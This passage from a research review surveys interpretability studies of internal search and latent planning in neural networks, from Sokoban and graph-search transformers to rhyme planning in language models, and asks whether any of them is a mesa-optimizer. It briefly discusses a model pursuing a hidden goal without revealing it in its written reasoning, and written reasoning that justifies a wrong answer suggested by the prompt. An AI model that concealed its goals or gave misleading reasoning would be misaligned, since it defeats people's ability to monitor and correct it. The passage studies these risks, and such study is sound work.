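Searching from both ends saves a program a lot of work. With three options at each step and a solution ten steps long, a forward search may have to examine $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences, whereas two searches of five steps each examine $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. The DRC updates every square at every tick, whether or not there is a path there, so it doesn't save work in this way. It does save time, because two segments that grow towards each other need about half as many ticks to connect.

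Joining the segments is also easier for the network than for a bidirectional search program, which must check whether a state reached from one side has also been reached from the other. In the DRC, forward and backward segments use the same channels, so they become one path as soon as they touch. The recovered rules do not guarantee that they will touch. For bidirectional searches with heuristics, *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered* rejected the long-held view that they performed poorly because their frontiers passed each other without meeting.

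Treating each box separately makes the search much smaller but ignores how boxes affect one another. In the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built, the agent gave up an otherwise attractive push because it would have blocked the way to a second box. A textbook search would find this conflict by tracking the positions of the agent and both boxes together. It is not obvious how extension, pruning and inhibition along a single box's path would produce the same decision.

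### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which shortens its walk. The researchers also saw the plan change for no apparent reason when they altered an obstacle's shape or moved the agent by one square, and the new plan was not always better.

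Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, as long as the two are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. This would make the segments more likely to meet, and it must come from learned guidance beyond the extension kernels. In a search program, the heuristic provides this guidance by determining what to extend next. The researchers have therefore explained more about how the network extends a path than about how it chooses where to extend it.

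Some of the guidance may come from the 21 unlabelled channels. The researchers are confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, several of which predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. But they describe the unlabelled channels as sometimes important and apparently more active in difficult levels, where planning matters most. The labels also don't fully explain what the other channels do. Removing one object channel, which responds to boxes and targets, changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

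The DRC's board-shaped memory helped make the method practical, since a researcher can look at a channel and see a route. Transformers and other designs may represent plans differently, and Taufeeque and colleagues caution that these networks may also learn a different algorithm.

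## What have small transformers learned on trees and mazes?

Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out the Sokoban network's algorithm without a known answer to compare it with. Other researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers to find paths, a task with well-understood textbook algorithms. A program can generate as many of these puzzles as needed and check every answer. Unlike the DRC, an ordinary transformer must do any look-ahead for a single step in one pass through its layers.

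### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each puzzle is a tree of 16 nodes, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The input lists the tree's edges, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

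After training on 150,000 trees, a small transformer gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have done this by memorizing answers, since even a single chain of 16 nodes can be labeled in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways.

In the smaller tree below, the root is A and the goal is I.

```
          A
        /   \
       B     C
      / \   / \
     D   E F   G
        / \
       H   I
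```

The first step is the hardest because nothing about B or C shows which of them leads to I. A program that worked downwards might have to explore both branches. Working upwards from I involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. The network learned to work upwards, a method called backward chaining.

For each edge, the first layer copies the parent's name to the position of the child's name in the input, so that the position for I also records that I's parent is E. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will produce its answer. In each later layer, the attention head finds the edge that leads down to the node the network has reached and copies that edge's parent to the last position.

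| Layer | Edge found | Node copied to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | I, the goal |
| 2 | E to I | E |
| 3 | B to E | B |
| 4 | A to B | A, the root |

The climb has reached the root, so the correct first step is B, the node just below the root. The network outputs B, then runs again with B as its current node and repeats the climb to find E. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges in one forward pass.

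Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal. In the example this is B, and the head's output should be the same for any other tree in which B is two edges above the goal, however different the rest of that tree is. The researchers swapped the outputs of heads between such pairs of trees and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

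$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, measured in three cases: after the swap, for random guessing, and for the intact network. A value of 100% means the swap did no damage. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching gives, because the swap tests what information each head supplies as well as whether the network needs it.

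*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks trained on mazes would not rediscover the methods programmers use. A tree is a maze without loops, so this result counts against the prediction. The network learned a separate copy of the climbing step in each layer after the first, although the essay had given the need for such duplication as a reason to doubt that networks would learn these methods.

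### When the path is longer than the network is deep

For paths with more than five edges, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at input positions it no longer uses, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens.

Suppose the path has eight edges, with nodes numbered from 0 at the root to 8 at the goal. After four layers, the last position holds nodes 8, 7, 6 and 5. A register token that started at node 5 would hold 5, 4, 3 and 2, and one that started at node 2 would hold 2, 1 and 0. The last layers can join these pieces where they overlap, which connects the goal to the root and identifies node 1 as the first step.

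The researchers could decode the stored pieces using a probe, with an F1 score of about 93%. They then replaced the contents of the register tokens with contents from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths, as the account predicts.

The method depends partly on luck. The edges come before the goal in the input, and each position can only use information from earlier positions, so the choice of starting nodes can't depend on the goal. Each register token tends to start from the same label in every tree, so the resulting pieces may not connect.

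The last two layers therefore also use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This doesn't help at A in the example, because both B and C have children, but it would favour B if C were a leaf. The heuristic works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

The network looks ahead and represents a plan, but backward chaining in a tree is not search under the definition used here, because only one route leads to the goal and the network never has to compare routes. It also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, but it joins these climbs where they overlap rather than choosing the best one.

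Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on edges listed in random order but analysed it only on lists that start with the leaves and end at the root. They also trained networks with four heads per layer to find paths in more general graphs, but found these networks too complicated to interpret by hand.

### A project to find and retarget search in mazes

Michael Ivanitskiy led *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a project to find, understand and retarget the search process inside transformers. He had worked at Conjecture with NicholasKees and janus, who wrote *Searching for Search*. His team chose mazes, which they described to the network as a list of connected squares in random order, followed by a start and a target.

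*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results. The better of its two main networks, with about 9.6 million weights, gave exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6-by-6 mazes without loops. It reached the target in 99.2% of them, but only 84.0% of its paths obeyed the walls, so in at least 15% of the mazes it reached the target by going through a wall. On 7-by-7 mazes with forks, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but fewer than 30% of its paths obeyed the walls. The network had apparently learned to end at the target more reliably than it had learned to avoid walls.

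Linear probes could reconstruct the layout of the whole maze from the activations at a single position, just before the path begins. They worked best after the second layer. The network's performance and this internal map improved most sharply during the same periods of training. In their smaller network, the researchers found an attention head that mostly attends to squares one legal step away from the current one. But they had trained that network only on mazes without forks, where it mostly has to follow a corridor. All of this evidence was correlational, and they left finding the full maze-solving circuit to future work.

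A year later, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that such networks use their maps. They trained two networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and used small networks called sparse autoencoders to break their activations down into features, much like those in the study of the chess network BT4. Some of the features represented individual connections between squares. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection missing from the maze, the network could choose a path that fitted the altered maze. Switching features off worked less well.

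One of the networks represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. An edit along a single linear probe's direction would have disturbed both, which helps explain why earlier edits based on such probes had failed.

The project had found a world model that affects behaviour, which planning requires, but had not found a procedure that uses the model to compare routes. It therefore had no search process to retarget, and the edits changed the map rather than the target. The mazes in the 2024 study also had no loops, so each had only one solution and the network did not need to compare complete routes.

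### Searching a graph with dead ends

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used directed graphs, whose edges can be followed only one way. A node in these graphs can have several parents, so working backwards from the goal can also involve choices. The network is given the edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal.

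One study measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the network must look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In randomly generated graphs, this is usually only one or two steps. A network trained on such graphs did poorly on harder ones, even at depths that occasionally appeared in its training data. The researchers therefore also generated a balanced set, in which every depth is equally common and simple shortcuts do not help. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on new graphs with up to 41 nodes.

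To find out how the network worked, the researchers identified which attention operations mattered for a given input and what information each one relied on. The results fit an algorithm they call path merging. For each node, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, or of the nodes that lead to it. In each layer, the network merges one node's set with that of another node at the edge of the first set. If 5 is reachable from 3, and 3 from 1, a merge records that 5 is reachable from 1.

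Because both sets may already cover several steps, the distance can double with every layer, whereas backward chaining adds only one step per layer. The trained network had more layers than its training graphs required, so it did not always make the largest possible merge. This may explain why a network trained on depths up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

Path merging is closer to search than backward chaining is, because the network could compute where each branch leads and pick one that leads to the goal. However, the researchers looked for merges that connect the start to the goal along the correct path. These merges show how the network could confirm the right branch, but are weaker evidence about whether it evaluates the wrong ones. The researchers also allowed that other algorithms or heuristics might contribute on some inputs.

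The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding weights did not consistently help on graphs with up to 31 nodes. Larger networks reached partial success sooner but did not reach a full solution any more predictably.

Letting the network write down its steps did not solve the problem either. In one version, the network had to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough to learn this task, but it was still harder to learn on larger graphs.

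Saparov and colleagues concluded that greater scale alone would not produce robust search, though they did not rule out that much larger models might behave differently. They suggested that a different order of training examples or an architecture with loops might help. Their networks were tiny and learned a single task from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about large language models.

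### How far could a deeper network look?

A network may fail to learn a procedure even though its architecture could carry it out. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, separate these two questions. They prove that, for any $k \ge 3$, there is a transformer with $k$ layers that performs depth-first search with a look-ahead of

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. Before each move, this network checks whether any unvisited child of the current node can reach the goal within $L-1$ further steps. If so, it moves to such a child. Otherwise, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

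The formula follows from what the layers do. The first layer gathers the two ends of each edge, and the second finds the nodes one step away from each child. Each of the next $k-3$ layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer chooses the move. The extra 1 in the formula is the step from the current node to its child.

| Layers ($k$) | Doublings ($k-3$) | Distance covered from each child | Look-ahead ($L$) |
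|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

In the tree above, a four-layer network of this kind would choose B immediately, because I is two steps from B. The check doesn't identify which child is closest to the goal, so the network's route may not be the shortest.

Ma and Sojoudi set the weights of the $k$-layer network by hand, so the formula needs no training data. Their proof about training covers only a two-layer network that performs ordinary depth-first search and writes out each move. They fix the first layer and train only part of the second, from carefully chosen starting weights. The training data contain every possible relabelling of the nodes in one small graph, a short chain leading to a node with several children. Each example shows a correct search that visits the children one by one and backs up after each.

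Under these conditions, training makes the network's error approach zero on every directed graph of the same size. This strong generalisation result does not contradict the failures that Saparov and colleagues observed, because they trained whole networks from random weights. Ma and Sojoudi say in an appendix that training can reach the $k$-layer construction, but their proof does not cover this claim.

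An earlier paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees and write them out step by step, and that it then handles unseen trees. Ma and Sojoudi point out that trees hardly require search because only one path connects any two nodes.

### Would other training produce the same procedures?

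The tree and graph experiments show that gradient descent can find a search-like procedure that fits into a few layers, which settles one point from the earlier debate about search. But these networks were trained only to find paths, so they could use nearly every layer for the same repeated step. A language model has to share its layers among many tasks. Training on a mixture of path-finding and unrelated tasks would show how much of the procedure remains when a network has to share its layers, but none of these studies did that.

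The training data also mattered a great deal. Saparov and colleagues got a robust search procedure only after removing the shortcuts, and a network trained on ordinary random graphs did not learn one. Most training data still contain shortcuts. These results therefore make it plausible that a network trained for another purpose could learn to search where heuristics fail, but they are not evidence that any such network has.

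## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which learned only to find paths, a language model learns to predict text of every kind, and only some of that text calls for planning. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass gives every possible next token a probability, and one of those tokens is added to the text before the next pass. Later passes can use the activations that earlier passes computed, so a model could in principle select a word well before writing it.

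Many current models reason in writing before they answer. If a model writes that its second line should end in "night", anyone can read that plan without looking inside the network. Latent planning takes place only in the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines it by two conditions. First, the model must represent a word or concept internally, and this representation must cause the model to write the word at least two tokens later (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one (backward planning).

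Their example of forward planning alone is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation does not affect the words leading up to "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen care about the distinction partly because people can monitor written reasoning. A model that planned well without writing its plans down could work towards a hidden goal without revealing it in its text. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites behavioural evidence that written reasoning can leave things out. When a prompt pushes a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies it, so it must have been considering that answer before it wrote the reasoning. But this takes little planning, because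 the prompt supplies the answer.

### Traces of later words

The first experiments looked for later words in earlier activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For example, the model reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and continues with "New York City". They took the activations at "in" and inserted them into a run on an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out later words. At the best layer, the altered run predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it.

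The method was most accurate when GPT-J gave its next token a high probability. When that probability was above 90%, the method predicted the following token correctly 95% of the time, compared with 26% when it was below 30%. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier. "York" often follows "New", so a model can have both in its activations without planning. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output far in advance even though the model has nothing to plan.

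Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why such information is there at all. It might consist of "breadcrumbs", by-products of predicting the next token that happen to help later. Or the model might do "pre-caching", which means computing something now that is useful only later. Training can encourage pre-caching because the error at every later position also depends on what the model computed earlier. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$, the total training signal is

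$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction, while those with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the $j > i$ terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it was.

The first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number. It usually has to repeat that number, but occasionally it must instead apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. This is much easier if the network has already calculated the function at each position. Even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering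 zero. The ordinarily trained network had learned to calculate the function in advance, even though any given result would probably never be needed.

Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, in both ways.

| Training | Prediction error on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

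The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, although its training never rewarded it for computing anything at those tokens for later use. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what GPT-2 gains from its earlier computations. In a family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with size, and Wu and colleagues concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models. They had to start those runs from models that had already finished ordinary training, so the comparison is less clean than the one for GPT-2. Pre-caching is also much broader than planning, since a model can prepare something useful for later without having chosen what it will write.

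### The rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published the experiment that most later work tries to reproduce. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, where the topic (carrots) and the sound would both favour "rabbit". To check, they replaced part of the network with a simplified copy built from features, much as in the study of the chess network BT4. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit".

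| Point in the text | Features in the trace |
|---|---|
| End of the first line | the sound to rhyme with |
| Line break | the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" |
| Just before "like" | comparisons, such as phrases beginning "like a" |
| Just before the last word | an instruction-like feature that raises the probability of "rabbit" |

The candidates were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. They also contributed to the word "like", three words before the rhyme, because a comparison is a convenient way to connect a hungry man to a rabbit.

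A trace through a simplified copy may misrepresent the original network, so the researchers edited the original. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word when they made the edit at the line break, but had no effect at any other position. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the model also changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". This example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

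The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Neither word had to rhyme with the first line. For example, the model originally followed a line about moonlight with one ending in "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote about a "meadow's verdant green". Other results were more awkward, such as a robot "who tried to be helpful and green". In one published example, inserting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

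These edits show that Haiku can write towards a word placed at the line break, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does so by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, also pointed out that the company had used its own model and tools, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on the same system.

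### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study) applied the method to five Qwen-3 models, which have published weights and range in size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They first looked for a much shorter plan. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the profession. To choose "an", it needs to have already predicted "accountant".

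All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, which is the more common case. The two smallest never wrote "an". The middle sizes sometimes did, and only the model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the cases that required "an" right. In a similar task about the number of dogs left, the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that answer when choosing the verb before it, so they still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

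The traces showed features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an". Removing these features made the models worse at predicting "an" but hardly affected "a". Where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. These mid-sized models apparently have the mechanism but do not activate it reliably.

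Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations, but their results fit neither well. The first is that the feature for "accountant" resembles the output for "an" closely enough to raise its probability directly, with no steps in between. When they froze all the other features, leaving only such direct effects, the effects became much weaker. The second is that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word. But the models also used planning features for "is 1", which a model is unlikely to treat as one word.

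*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) adds evidence from probes. At the position where a model chooses between "a" and "an", a probe's top five predictions in late layers included the word that would follow the article about 90% of the time. This result alone would show only that the word can be decoded, but it agrees with the results of the interventions on Qwen-3.

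This kind of plan reaches only two words ahead, but it meets both conditions because the upcoming noun changes the article before it. It is also about the most practised case of planning in English, because the choice of article comes up in nearly every training paragraph.

### Couplets in open models

Rhyming requires planning further ahead, and Qwen-3 did much less planning on this task. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and let each model finish the couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% of its lines at least matched the vowel. But the traces showed a different procedure from Haiku's. The model starts the second line with little planning for how it will end. As the line nears its end, features that detect this become active and make the model attend to the last word of the first line. It then retrieves that word's sound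 and picks a word that matches.

To test for planning directly, the researchers edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line, suppressing the original sound and strengthening another. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers cut the last word off each new line and found that the remaining words did not set up the new rhyme. With the edit still in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the old version of the line as after the new one. Without the edit, it finished the new version with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

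The larger models showed hints of more planning. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active a little before the word itself, and the model then wrote a short phrase ending in that word, "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the models' continuations of simple children's stories, larger models more often produced a whole fitting phrase, though few outputs met every requirement and the result depended on how strong the steering was.

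Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with scale but develops piecemeal. A model learns to plan where planning reduces its training error enough to justify the capacity it uses, so it may plan ahead to choose "an" but not to make a rhyme. They found no mechanism that handles both. This is closer to the patchwork that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted than to the single reusable search routine that Wentworth expected. However, a 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the tasks hardly require a search routine.

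Ma and Rui used less compute-intensive tools to extend the search to larger models. Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information that their probes could read at the line break. In their patching experiment, they paired first lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced one line's activations at a single position, in every layer, with those from the other line, and counted how often the finished line rhymed with the other word.

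| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62. Both edits work in that model because replacing the last word also changes the information that reaches the line break. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Patching these heads along the path from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, close to the 63% from overwriting everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching any one head alone had no measurable effect.

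The percentages come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each. A second method with much more data gave the same pattern in the three largest models, so the contrast between Gemma and the others looks reliable. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* had also found that most open models with up to 30 billion weights keep relying on the last word. Nobody knows why Gemma-3-27B differs. Size alone can't explain it, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

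Ma and Rui measured the sound of Gemma's finished line, so they showed that the model carries the rhyme forward to the line break and uses it from there. This leaves open whether Gemma has picked a particular word by then, and whether it chooses the rest of the line to suit that word. Haiku is still the only model in these studies for which there is causal evidence of both in a couplet.

### Early commitment in small models

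Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and at first reported success. In one test, the poem's third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out", added one for "around", and repeated the edit at each of the 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% with the edit at the last position and stayed near one in 20 million with it at any other. In Gemma, the effect was largest at the last position for 70% of 136 such combinations.

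The graph has the same shape as Anthropic's, a flat line with one sharp peak, but here the peak is at the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to write the rhyme word. The edit therefore changes the next word rather than a plan for a later one. Jacopin acknowledged the difference in a July 2026 correction, after further experiments had shown that the line break, where Haiku's plan is found, has no causal effect in these two models. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes.

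The remaining claim is that a model commits to an answer partway through the layers of a single pass. In Gemma, rhyme words appear at layer 14 of 26 and persist to the output. In Llama, which has only 16 layers, they appear in layers 11 to 14 and are gone by the last one. Llama also rhymes unreliably. Jacopin calls the pattern in Gemma "prolepsis", meaning that the model settles on an answer early, some attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. He suggests that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit in this way, but he now presents this as a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing two models that differ in many other respects. Recall of facts followed the same pattern in different layers, so the pattern may have little to do with planning.

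Jacopin describes the shallower model as searching without committing. Under the definitions used here, that overstates the evidence. Several rhyming words became visible in the middle layers, but the experiments do not show that the model worked out what would follow from choosing any of them.

### Does reinforcement learning add look-ahead?

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. The model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it wrote itself, so a bad start can make the ending worse and planning has more benefit.

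Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, as they learned tic-tac-toe. The models wrote out some reasoning and then a move. They earned a reward for legal moves in some runs and for optimal moves in others. Untrained models that used the same answer format chose an optimal move in 0.4% to 8% of positions, and trained models did so in 27% to 76%.

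Training changed the activations less than it changed the play. Whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed were perfectly decodable before training, and training mostly made the game's progress more prominent in the middle layers. Information about strategy, such as whether the player must block or has a guaranteed win, was only partly decodable before training and no easier to decode afterward. The best model also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time. A player who worked out the consequences of each move would have little reason to treat such boards differently.

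Nagar and Tan also swapped activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, the swap made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without it. Swapping at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The move therefore seems to be determined late in the network, well after the layers that training had changed most.

This is evidence that a model can learn to play better without representing threats and forced wins more clearly, at least before it starts to write. The researchers read the representations at the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning began, and they note that they would have missed anything the model built up while writing. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the written look-ahead matches anything internal, and it can't rule out that these models search through their written reasoning. Tic-tac-toe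 is also a poor test of whether a model needs to search, because it has only 5,478 positions and the models trained on most of them.

### Is choosing a rhyme in advance a kind of search?

Haiku clearly looks ahead when it writes the couplet, since a representation of a future word helps it choose the present one. It is less clear whether Haiku has a plan in the full sense. The Sokoban network represents every square of a box's route, but in Haiku the researchers found only a representation of the line's last word and some features for the kind of phrase that would lead to it. The model might work out the other words as it writes.

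Search would require the model to compare candidate words by the lines they lead to. The model did have more than one candidate, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break, and "habit" took over when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But nothing in the experiment shows that the model considered what a line ending in "habit" would look like and found it worse. The carrot in the first line favours "rabbit" by association, so a rule that picks the most strongly associated word with the right sound would produce the same features and respond to the same edits. Writing towards the word may need only a learned tendency to put "like a" before an animal.

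This places Haiku's rhyme at the second level of the ordering set out earlier, where the decoded future affects behaviour. The chess and Sokoban studies got further because a position has consequences that researchers can calculate and then block or alter. The consequences of a rhyme are much harder to specify. Researchers could look for first lines where the most obvious rhyme leads to an awkward sentence, and check whether the model drops that candidate before it starts to write.

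Evidence that models represent several options needs the same caution. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, in several tasks, compressed versions of a model's activations keep information about correct continuations that the model did not use. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible explanations. The model may have worked out where the alternatives lead. It may only represent how things in the problem relate, which is enough to imply the alternatives. Or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. Only the first would be a step towards search, and decoding alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

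### Longer texts and larger models

How far ahead a model plans appears to depend on what its task requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how much the computation before one token reveals about later tokens. For text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. For a long path-finding task, it extended much further, because choosing a good first step requires some information about the rest of the path. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan where they need to. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to study models while they wrote out their reasoning and also found a short horizon, which it calls "myopic". A model that can write down its intermediate steps may have little need to hold a long plan internally.

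Ma and Rui trained probes to predict what a model would write later in ordinary prose. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing common words. Probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. So models don't seem to represent specific later words all the time. They might still represent roughly where a paragraph is going, which a probe for exact tokens would miss.

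The causal experiments cover a narrow range of tasks: choosing an article before a noun, a verb before a number, and the end of a rhyming line. Ma and Rui suggest testing prose, computer code and multi-step reasoning next. The range of models is also limited. The largest had 70 billion weights, and the most detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. None of these studies looked inside the leading models of 2026, which have had far more of the reinforcement learning that Hanna and Ameisen expect to encourage planning. Planning increased with size in models of up to 14 billion weights, which gives some reason to expect more of it in the leading models, but Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B show that size is an unreliable guide.

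The tools partly explain the gap. Tracing features requires training a simplified copy of much of the network, and few such copies exist for large open models. Patching takes far fewer resources, but researchers have to know in advance which word to look for. That works for a couplet, where the plan ends in a single word, but a model with a hidden goal might never write a word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader decision, such as a refusal or a particular piece of advice, and tracing back what led to it. They say this is possible in principle but that few researchers have tried it.

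## Is any of these networks a mesa-optimizer?

A network can look ahead, and even plan, without being a mesa-optimizer. Under the definition Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, a mesa-optimizer must have a space of options, search that space internally, represent an objective explicitly, and select options by how well they score on that objective. The table shows how the main cases compare with these conditions. It includes one new case, in-context regression, in which a transformer fits a formula to its input as it reads.

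| Network | Options | Internal search | Explicit objective | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (chess) | legal moves, sometimes two lines of play | not established | none found | move scores decide, but what they measure is unclear |
| DRC (Sokoban) | partial routes for each box | yes, on current evidence | disputed | yes, the stronger activation wins |
| Tree transformer | a single path | no | a stored goal, but no scores | no |
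| In-context regression | linear prediction rules | yes, if gradient descent counts | disputed | the error determines each adjustment |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (rhymes) | a few rhyming words | not established | none found | unknown |

Having options excludes almost nothing. An image classifier chooses among labels, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimizers.

The requirement of internal search rules out more of these networks. The tree transformer climbs the only path between goal and root, so it has no alternatives to compare. Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela looks ahead, but Jenner pointed out that a network could do this without searching, by following one promising line and falling back on a move that looks safe if that line turned out badly. He strongly suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines. Cruz's later experiments with two competing lines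 support this, but they don't show whether each line's score reflects where the line leads.

Haiku may not be a mesa-optimizer either, even though it plans its rhymes. One alignment researcher prefers the term "mesa-induction" for a network that learns patterns from its context, and thinks planning ahead can still be pure prediction. On this view, Haiku works out which word is likely to end the line and what usually comes before such a word, without pursuing a goal.

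The tree transformer also shows that a network can represent a goal explicitly without searching. Its first layer copies the goal to the position where the answer will appear, but the network never scores anything against it. The Sokoban network, by contrast, clearly selects among routes but has no obvious place where it stores the goal.

### A transformer that fits a rule as it reads

The best-known claim to have found mesa-optimization comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which studied networks trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences, not to play games or plan. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and the next item is that list multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. The matrix is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences, so the network can't memorise it and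 has to infer it from earlier items.

A statistician would look for the matrix $\Phi$ that makes the squared prediction error on those items as small as possible:

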